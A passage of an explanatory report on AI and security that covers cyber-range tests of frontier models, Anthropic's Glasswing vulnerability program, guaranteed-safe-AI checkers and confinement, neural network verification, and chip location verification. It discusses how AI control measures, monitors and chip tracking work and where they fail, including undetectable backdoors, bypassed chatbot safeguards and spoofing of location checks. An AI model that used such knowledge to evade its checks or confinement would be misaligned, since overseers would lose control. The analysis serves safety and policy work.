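The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking ability of advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 that Anthropic model became the first to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

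Both networks were small and had no active defenders, so AISI built a harder one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated endpoint protection and a dedicated machine for administrators among the protections. The models started with a network connection but no login for the company's systems, and had to recover an administrator's password hash from the research division.

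The two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest of the model's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would beat the range.

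The test still favored the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was watching the network or responding to intrusions. A Windows protection for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and proofs about code would not have caught that error. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

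Zero Energy is good evidence that attacking has become cheap, but it included no defenders, so it cannot measure the balance between attack and defense. A fair test would give a defending team the same models as the attackers and a comparable budget, then record who wins as both budgets grow. AISI has tried the defensive half on a small scale. In a two-week sprint, its staff used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems.

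### Defenders with a head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a large experiment in giving defenders stronger tools first. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview, which it considered too easy to misuse for a public release. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says the project's partners together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software within a month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed 90.6 percent of them.

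Patching was much slower. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to report fewer at a time.

The gap between findings and fixes widened over the following months. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes. By November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 and 217, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 recorded fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

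The 0.6 percent fix rate probably makes the program look worse than it is. Anthropic had published only 7,349 of the findings, and the fix rate among those is about 3 percent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the program, so they miss repairs that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco make quietly in their own products. VulnCheck also sells information about vulnerabilities, so it is hardly neutral. Still, 15 recorded fixes in about two months is very few.

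VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the important ones in time. The low count could also support the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument, which Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so finding them does little to reduce attacks.

Companies repair their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, without first having to persuade a volunteer to read a report. This suggests that the main bottleneck is the number of people available to check and install repairs, which better models may only partly ease.

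The head start may also be short. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. AISI later measured narrower gaps but cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps in capability as quickly.

### Patching, legacy systems and suppliers

A patch protects users only after they install it. Verizon's annual study of data breaches tracks a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The data end in October 2025, before AI tools greatly increased the number of flaws discovered. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised dealing with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days".

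These numbers put many organizations below the one-half threshold in the 100-flaw model. The 26 percent fix rate is not exactly the model's p, because it counts only flaws that attackers already use and doesn't measure whether defenders or attackers reached each flaw first. But it is so far below one half that better bug-finding alone would probably help attackers more than it helps these organizations.

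Flaws in third-party code take the longest to fix. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari) describes research that found half of them still unfixed after 358 days. If organizations fix the same share of the remaining flaws each day, about 84 percent remain after 90 days, the usual period before researchers publish a flaw. Developers also sometimes fix a flaw in the main version of a project but not in the versions people are using, a problem discussed in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). These missing fixes used to be very hard to find but are now very easy to find, and attackers can look for them too.

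Proven software would avoid much of this work, because a component without a given class of flaws never needs a patch for it. It would also protect users when attackers strike before a patch exists, which the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes as increasingly common. But organizations have to install the proven component first, and those that take 43 days to apply a patch will not replace an old operating system quickly. The NCSC advises owners to take legacy systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them, but a hospital whose scanner runs only on such a system may not be able to do so.

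Another difficulty is that many suppliers have few people to do the work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey in which 11 of 23 critical open-source projects had only one or two maintainers. Attackers can also tamper with software after its authors finish writing it. In December 2024, attackers broke into the system that builds Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, and inserted malicious code into the versions that users downloaded. A proof about the original source code would still have been valid, but users would also have needed a way to check that their download was built from that source and nothing else.

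### How breaches begin

SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that about 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's study began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability. Abuse of credentials, such as stolen passwords, accounted for 13 percent and social engineering, in which attackers deceive people, for 16 percent. SecurityWeek doesn't give the share of breaches due to misconfiguration, but it reports that only 23 percent of outside suppliers had fully corrected missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts.

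Flawless software could prevent at most about 31 percent of breaches at the point of entry, and a realistic share is lower. If memory-safety violations make up 70 percent of vulnerabilities, as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates, they would account for about 22 percent of breaches. Eliminating these violations from half of the exposed software would prevent about 11 percent of breaches, assuming no attacker found another way in.

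This estimate is rough because the 70 percent is a share of vulnerabilities, and attackers may prefer other kinds. The upper limit is close to ARIA's 30 to 40 percent for pure cyber attacks, although ARIA measured losses rather than the number of breaches.

Proofs can also limit the damage after a break-in, which statistics on how attackers get in do not measure. If an employee falls for a fake login page, isolation like that in the HACMS trials might confine the intruder to one partition instead of exposing all of the company's systems. But isolation does not help if the stolen account already has permission to read the valuable files.

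### Who reaches the defensive side of the curve

The 2026 backlog may be temporary, because old software contains a finite number of flaws and developers can use the same models to catch new ones before release. Anthropic expects important code to eventually be far better hardened than it is today. The xv6 project suggests that proofs are becoming easy enough to produce to remove whole classes of flaws, which would relieve the maintainers who now have to read thousands of reports. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports this optimistic view, provided that defenders find a large majority of flaws and do so faster than programmers introduce new ones.

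*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives skeptics a strong argument that the promised advantage depends on companies investing in defense. If attackers invest and a company does not, the attackers win there. The Verizon figures suggest that this describes many organizations. Attackers blocked at well-defended companies can also turn to poorly defended ones, and AI makes it cheaper to attack many of them at once.

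Both views fit the evidence, but for different defenders. A browser maker that controls its own code and updates its users automatically could plausibly reach the point where more investment favors defense. A small hospital with old equipment and no security staff probably won't. Garfinkel and Dafoe say it is sometimes better to speak of *an* offense-defense balance, for a given goal and set of actors, than of *the* balance. Proofs could help the hospital most if suppliers built them into the products it buys anyway, because the hospital would then be protected without investing in security itself.

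*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) goes further and questions whether it is useful to ask which side is ahead, since the goal is to move the balance toward defense either way. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing security tools, but it is less helpful for judging claims of defense dominance, which depend on how far the balance moves.

### Beyond software

More investment does not favor defenders in every domain, and Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defense as an example. If each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that gets through hits with probability Q, then A missiles against D interceptors produce on average Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A) hits. With P = 0.8 and Q = 1, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. The number of hits would stop growing only if defenders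 could fill the sky with interceptors, and the interceptors would probably get in one another's way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. Defense looks harder there than in software, because defenders cannot redesign the human body the way they can rewrite a program and easily copy the repair to every machine. There is also no complete specification of a healthy person against which to prove anything. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one, so giving defenders the better model might not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, though a single study is weak evidence for such a broad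 claim.

Publishing knowledge may also have the opposite effect in biology. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that open source code helps defenders more than hackers, partly because programmers fix flaws when they learn of them. Publishing a way to make a virus more contagious doesn't lead to a similar repair in the people it could infect.

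Optimists can best reply that defenders don't need a cure for every possible pathogen. Air filters work as well against a new airborne virus as against a known one, and there are far fewer routes of infection than possible viruses. Covering those routes with ventilation and protective equipment, rather than proofs, could in principle produce the kind of saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. Formal verification would help mainly with the machines involved. Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesizer won't produce any sequence on a prohibited list, but biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on it.

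## Proving that an AI system stays within limits

Engineers can reason about an ordinary program line by line, but a neural network is harder to analyze because its behavior comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, that no programmer wrote. Researchers can try to prove properties of the weights, check each action the network proposes before a machine carries it out, or prove that the surrounding software confines the network. Proofs about weights work only for networks far smaller than today's leading models, so the serious proposals for advanced AI rely mostly on checking and confinement.

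### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that carry a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence that a system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A developer could also plant a backdoor that is practically impossible for testers to detect unless they know its trigger.

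Their framework has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

Proofs about ordinary code often need no world model, because a specification such as "the result is the midpoint" concerns only inputs and outputs. A proof that a dose of chlorine will not harm anyone does need one, because the harm depends on what happens after the command leaves the computer.

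Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | Intermediate levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 1: a learned simulator nobody can inspect. 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics. 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
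| Specification (0–7) | None | 2: written rules that another AI system interprets. 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: standardized tests. 5: automated attacks guided by the system's internal states | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

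They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8, where testers can calculate how much they have left unexamined. But a strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model. A level-9 proof based on a level-1 simulator shows only that the AI system is safe inside that simulator.

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a more ambitious version a year earlier. They want a hierarchy of "provably compliant" parts that starts with sensors, memory and processors, because attackers have broken verified software by exploiting the hardware it runs on. They also claimed that proof is the only route to control. The 2024 paper, which they co-authored, is more cautious and treats guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio that includes ordinary testing.

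### A chlorine pump with a checker

A hypothetical water-treatment plant shows how the components fit together. An AI system decides every ten minutes how much chlorine to add to a tank of drinking water. Too little lets bacteria grow, and too much makes the water unsafe to drink. The numbers are invented, and concentrations are in milligrams per liter.

1. **World model.** The next concentration equals the current one, plus the dose *d*, minus a loss of between 0 and 0.1. The loss varies with temperature and dirt, and the model allows any value in that range. The sensor's reading *r* may be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction.
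2. **Specification.** The concentration must never fall below 0.5 or rise above 4.
3. **Proposal.** The AI system suggests a dose. It can be a network of any size, because the checker never looks inside it.
4. **Check.** The checker must prove that even the worst case stays within the limits, which means that r + 0.1 + d ≤ 4 and r − 0.1 + d − 0.1 ≥ 0.5. If the reading is 3.7 and the AI system proposes 0.3, the concentration could reach 4.1, so the checker rejects the dose. A dose of 0.2 would pass.
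5. **Fallback.** When the checker rejects a dose, a simple controller takes over. It adds 0.2 if the reading is below 1 and otherwise adds nothing.

Engineers must also prove that the fallback is safe from every permitted state. If the reading is at least 1, the true concentration is at least 0.9. With no dose, it cannot rise and falls to 0.8 at worst. If the reading is below 1, the true concentration is below 1.1. The dose of 0.2 exceeds the loss, so the concentration rises, but to no more than 1.3. Because the fallback can take over at any time, the checker needs to check only the next step.

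Switching the pump off would be a bad fallback because the chlorine would eventually run out. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, which cannot safely disable their controllers while moving.

The argument depends on the world model, so the plant also needs a monitor to check it. If the model is right, the next reading must lie between r + d − 0.3 and r + d + 0.2. If sewage leaks into the tank and raises the loss to 0.6 per step, the next reading will fall below that range and set off an alarm. The usual fallback cannot keep up with such a loss, so the plant needs another one that relies on fewer assumptions, such as closing the outlet and calling an operator. The monitor could miss a slowly drifting sensor, which is a good reason to install a second sensor of a different type.

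Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The pump makes 144 decisions a day and 52,560 a year. If ε is one in 100,000, this lower bound is about 99.9 percent for a day but only 59 percent for a year. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period and then verifying it again, which reduces the risk over the year only if each review tests the model against new data.

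In the pump example, the range from 0.5 to 4 is a certificate because once the system is inside, it provably stays there. For a power grid with thousands of interacting quantities, nobody could find such a region by hand. ARIA plans to have AI systems train neural certificates, which are learned functions whose properties imply that the system is safe. A classic hand-written certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum coming to rest. As with proofs, checking a certificate is much easier than finding one.

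### Proofs about the weights

To prove something about a network's weights, a verifier has to cover every input in some range. For example, suppose a network has two neurons and one input *x* between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, the other does the same with −*x*, and the network adds the two results. The verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

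A simple verifier first calculates limits for each neuron separately. Each neuron can output as much as 1, so these limits prove only that the sum is at most 2, which is not enough to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the problem at *x* = 0. When *x* is positive, the second neuron outputs 0, and when *x* is negative, the first outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases.

Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, and 50 such neurons could produce more than a quadrillion. The leading tools calculate tighter limits, so they have far fewer cases to split.

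Researchers compare these tools each year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 sets, containing 3,618 problems in total (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The developers of the tool that placed second in 2026 built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

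| Problem set | Application | Parameters per network | Effective input dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of neural controllers | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Image recognition with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| ml4acopf | Power systems | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Lattice-shaped test networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
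| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

The table gives the sizes of the networks in the competition. Tools earn points only for problems they settle within the time limit, so these sizes overstate what the tools can reliably prove. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty, since some of the largest networks have only two inputs.

Even the largest entry is far smaller than a leading language model. The sizes of the most capable models are unpublished, but DeepSeek v3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGGNet16. It has about nine million times as many as the largest network in the ViT set, a network with the same basic architecture as language models.

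Even with a faster verifier, somebody must still state what to prove. A typical problem in verification competitions is to show that an image classifier gives the same answer when each pixel of one picture changes slightly. Those changes can be written as a numerical range for each pixel, but no similar range contains all the harmful requests a person might type to a chatbot.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by slightly loosening the specification, so judges could accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. The 2026 organizers ended this by checking counterexamples against the original specification. They still give points for counterexamples that miss by at most 0.0001, but no longer use them to overrule another tool's proof.

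Two of the 2026 tools offer a statistical method that scales better to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Other researchers try to replace the network with code they can verify. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the team then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. The speaker called it a toy example, and nobody has done anything similar for a whole language model.

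### Proofs about outputs and about confinement

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people can demand proof that an action is safe even from an AI system they do not understand. The pump's checker and a checker for AI-written code both work this way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives translation from C to Rust as one example. The verifier must show that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks specified kinds of security flaw. The world model is small because it covers only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

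Checking an AI system's outputs becomes impractical when their effects depend on people or on biology. For example, checking the outputs of an AI medical adviser would require a model of the human body and a specification that defines a correct diagnosis.

The alternative is to prove that the software around a model limits what it can reach, using the same kind of isolation that kept attackers inside one partition of the HACMS quadcopter. Such a proof remains valid when a developer switches to a larger model, because it doesn't depend on the model's behavior. But it does not cover what the model sends through permitted channels. A perfectly isolated model could still give a plant operator bad advice, and the operator might follow it.

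### What ARIA has changed

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", a workflow that would deploy powerful AI only with mathematical guarantees about its actions. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only this way. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to work on applications. ARIA (2025) also offered £18 million to a single organization to develop the machine learning.

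ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in late 2025. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA that he would probably have chosen no winner, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money into its toolkit for mathematical modeling and proof.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that rapid progress had proved this wrong. In the revised plan of May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

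The results up to late 2026 are mostly foundational. As of August, ARIA listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active and seven, including one on verifying neural networks, as closed. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes involved. In December, ARIA's programme page still described the toolkit as under construction and reported no deployed AI controller with a quantitative guarantee.

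ARIA has also put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes further awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. ARIA requires these teams to work in eight-week cycles and have a separate red team attack each verified system, so this part of the programme should produce clear evidence of success or failure before it ends in 2027.

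The programme has therefore moved from checking what AI systems do in the physical world toward using AI systems to prove software correct. ARIA still hopes to return to energy and transport as the tools improve. It attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the change is not evidence that checked controllers fail technically, but the original idea remains largely undemonstrated.

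### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules from which to prove things. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker makes the same point about biology, saying that the necessary models would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology and that about 40 percent of human RNA is still unexplained.

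Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model does not have to predict people or other complex systems. It can allow any behavior within some range, as the pump's model does with chlorine loss, and the proof must then hold across that whole range. This works where the range is narrow. But a person might do almost anything after reading a chatbot's answer, and a checker that allowed for all of it would reject every useful answer.

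They also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, this would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof must cover every permitted case. The AI system's own understanding of the world might also be in a form that nobody can inspect.

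Dickson also objects that, even with complete rules, software could not obtain accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone cannot supply. They propose including the uncertainty in the model, but this can restrict what the AI system is allowed to do. In the pump example, most sensible doses pass the check when the sensor error is 0.1. If the error exceeded 1.7, the worst cases in the two directions would conflict and the checker could not approve any dose based on that reading, so the guarantee would remain valid but the AI system could never act.

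Harm is hard to define formally. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a substitute measure may match people's judgment in normal conditions but stop matching it once an AI system optimizes for that measure. One remedy is to specify the behavior of the whole system instead of its parts. For example, engineers can require a car to keep a minimum distance from anything in its path, even though nobody can define exactly what it means to recognize a pedestrian in a camera image. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal goal too, but this shows only that those approaches share the problem.

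The remaining objection is about performance. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but considers such software uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that much of the work is done only once, because developers can reuse specifications and proof tools for each new system. That may be right for a pump or a compiler, which many customers use in the same way, but a general assistant takes on new tasks every day, and each would need its own specification.

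In reply to Dickson's post, a supporter of provable safety agreed with most of the specific criticisms but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles, but he expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics over the next decade and people to face much more powerful adversaries. The cheap software proofs of 2026 support his prediction about mathematics. They do little to address the objections about biology and harm, which are about what to prove.

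### Where the approach is credible now

The approach is most credible for tasks with few measurable quantities, dangers that engineers can state precisely, and a simple fallback that is safe to use from any permitted state. The checker must also finish before the decision is due. Most of the tasks in the table below come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the assessments are based on these conditions.

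| Task | What the checker would have to prove | Credible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing pump or similar controller | The measured quantity stays within fixed limits | Yes, with good sensors and a tested fallback |
| Translating code | The new program behaves like the old one | Yes, for small and medium-sized components |
| DNA synthesis | The machine makes nothing on a prohibited list | Yes, for the list itself, but not for unlisted dangers |
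| Power-grid control | The grid stays stable under expected faults | Partly, for selected limits and small networks |
| Self-driving car | The car obeys a set of driving rules in modeled scenarios | Partly, for a small core of rules |
| Medical diagnosis | The advice is correct for this patient | No |
| Stabilizing the climate | An intervention leaves the climate and ecosystems healthy | No |

Developers can still put provable limits on particular actions of a general-purpose assistant. A company could prove that its payment software never sends more than £500 a day on an AI agent's instructions, whatever the agent requests. The limit would not stop the agent from sending £500 to the wrong person.

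## Verifying where chips are and licensing their use

Software limits bind only the people who run the approved software, and anyone who smuggles in a thousand accelerators can run them without the checker. Controls on the chips themselves could reach such people, but an authority first has to know where the chips are. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimated that tens of thousands of chips a year evade US export controls. In October 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these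 controls, has a fairly small budget and outdated technology.

### Measuring distance by the delay of a reply

Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. For example, a verifier may want to check that a chip bought by a data center in Malaysia is still in the region.

1. The verifier sets up a landmark, which is a trusted server with an accurate clock at a known location, here Singapore.
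2. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, called the challenge, and records the time.
3. The chip signs the number with the private key in its hardware and sends the signature back.
4. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key registered for that chip.
5. The verifier converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

As in attestation, the random number rules out replies prepared in advance. Forwarding the challenge to a chip in another country does not help a cheater either, because the round trip delays the reply.

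If the round trip takes time T and signals travel at speed v, the chip is at most v × T / 2 away. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 km in a vacuum. A 10 ms round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of Singapore if the signal went through fiber, and within 1,500 km whatever route it took. Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold smuggled chips, is about 2,600 km away, so both limits exclude it.

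| Round trip to Singapore | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at the speed of light in vacuum | Does it exclude Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal went through fiber |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

The vacuum figure is the safer one, since radio and satellite links carry signals at nearly that speed.

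Timing a chip's replies to a landmark can prove that the chip is nearby but never that it is far away, because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. As the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* explains, delaying replies only enlarges the area where the chip might be. A reply that takes 30 ms could come from Shenzhen or from a building next door with a bad connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that regulators assume a chip is in a prohibited location whenever the measurements cannot rule that out. This would give honest owners a reason to keep their connections fast.

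Network congestion has the same effect as deliberate delay. If it adds 20 ms to a 10 ms round trip, the limit grows from 1,500 km to 4,500 km, which is still correct but no longer useful. Since congestion can only add time, the verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. If four attempts take 31, 14, 22 and 10 ms, the verifier calculates the limit from the 10 ms reply. Repetition doesn't remove permanent delays, such as a cable that takes a long detour or the time the chip needs to compute a signature, and each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the limit.

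Verifiers can try to correct for the usual delays, but this weakens the proof. Suppose traffic in a region typically covers only 100 km of straight-line distance per millisecond. A 10 ms round trip then suggests the chip is 500 km away, but an owner who rents a direct private fiber line could produce the same reading from 1,000 km away. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many landmarks and many measurements to make this deception harder. A corrected estimate is useful for detecting changes, but the uncorrected limit is better evidence that a chip has not crossed a border.

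Using several landmarks also narrows the area where the chip could be, because it must lie inside every landmark's circle. This matters most near borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so to rule out China, a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.9 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign it. For such places, O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite services with authenticated signals, which would require the owner to install antennas. Ordinary GPS is a poor choice because its signals do not get through data-center walls and are easy to fake.

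The guarantee holds only if the landmark is where the verifier thinks it is, its clock is right, and the chip's private key never leaves the chip. An attacker who slowed the landmark's clock could make a distant chip look close. O'Gara and colleagues describe a protocol that still works if an attacker controls some of the landmarks, but no arrangement of landmarks compensates for a stolen key.

### Trials and Fleet Intelligence

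Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful trial of the method on Nvidia H100s, using rented Google cloud servers as landmarks. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside the processors. Because the chips' owners cooperated, the trial does not show that the protocol would catch someone trying to fake a chip's location.

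Cost does not appear to be a serious obstacle. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. For a million chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, while a single advanced chip can cost $70,000. Renting existing cloud servers, as in the trial, might cost less. Transformer also cites research that put the cost of rolling out the update to firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) at under $1 million. In an earlier paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS compared several ways of locating chips and found delay-based schemes the most promising.

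The largest deployment is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia introduced in 2025. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends measurements to a cloud service run by Nvidia. These include how busy each GPU is, its power draw, temperature, memory errors and the state of its links to other GPUs, according to Converge Digest. The service's main commercial purpose is to help operators find idle or failing hardware.

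Nvidia has given only a general account of how the service locates chips. When the service was first reported, a company official said it would estimate a chip's position from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service supports three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but includes attestation only for the newer two. On Hopper chips such as the H100, an owner might therefore be able to send false readings by altering the monitoring program. The H100 trial suggests that the lack of attestation is a limit of the service rather than the chip.

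Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary service for most customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in that region had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. Nvidia did not automatically receive every user's location data. On November 30, shortly before its chief executive was due to face questions in Congress, the company announced a broader requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that all neoclouds (cloud companies specializing in AI computing) outside the United States must install the tool so that BIS can check the identity and location of their chips during audits. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed a deadline, how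 the audits will establish location, or any penalty for failing to comply.

Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that the company did not say how many GPUs the requirement applies to, so outsiders cannot calculate the share covered. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. 100,000 would be about 0.5 percent of that total, although the total includes chips inside the United States and from other manufacturers. A voluntary service is also likely to attract the customers who have least to hide.

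### Offline licensing

Location checks only produce information, whereas offline licensing would make a chip slow down or stop unless its owner kept supplying fresh licenses. A license here is a small signed file that the chip reads, separate from the government permit needed to export the chip. The chip doesn't need a connection to the issuer, so an operator can carry the file into a data center that is cut off from the internet.

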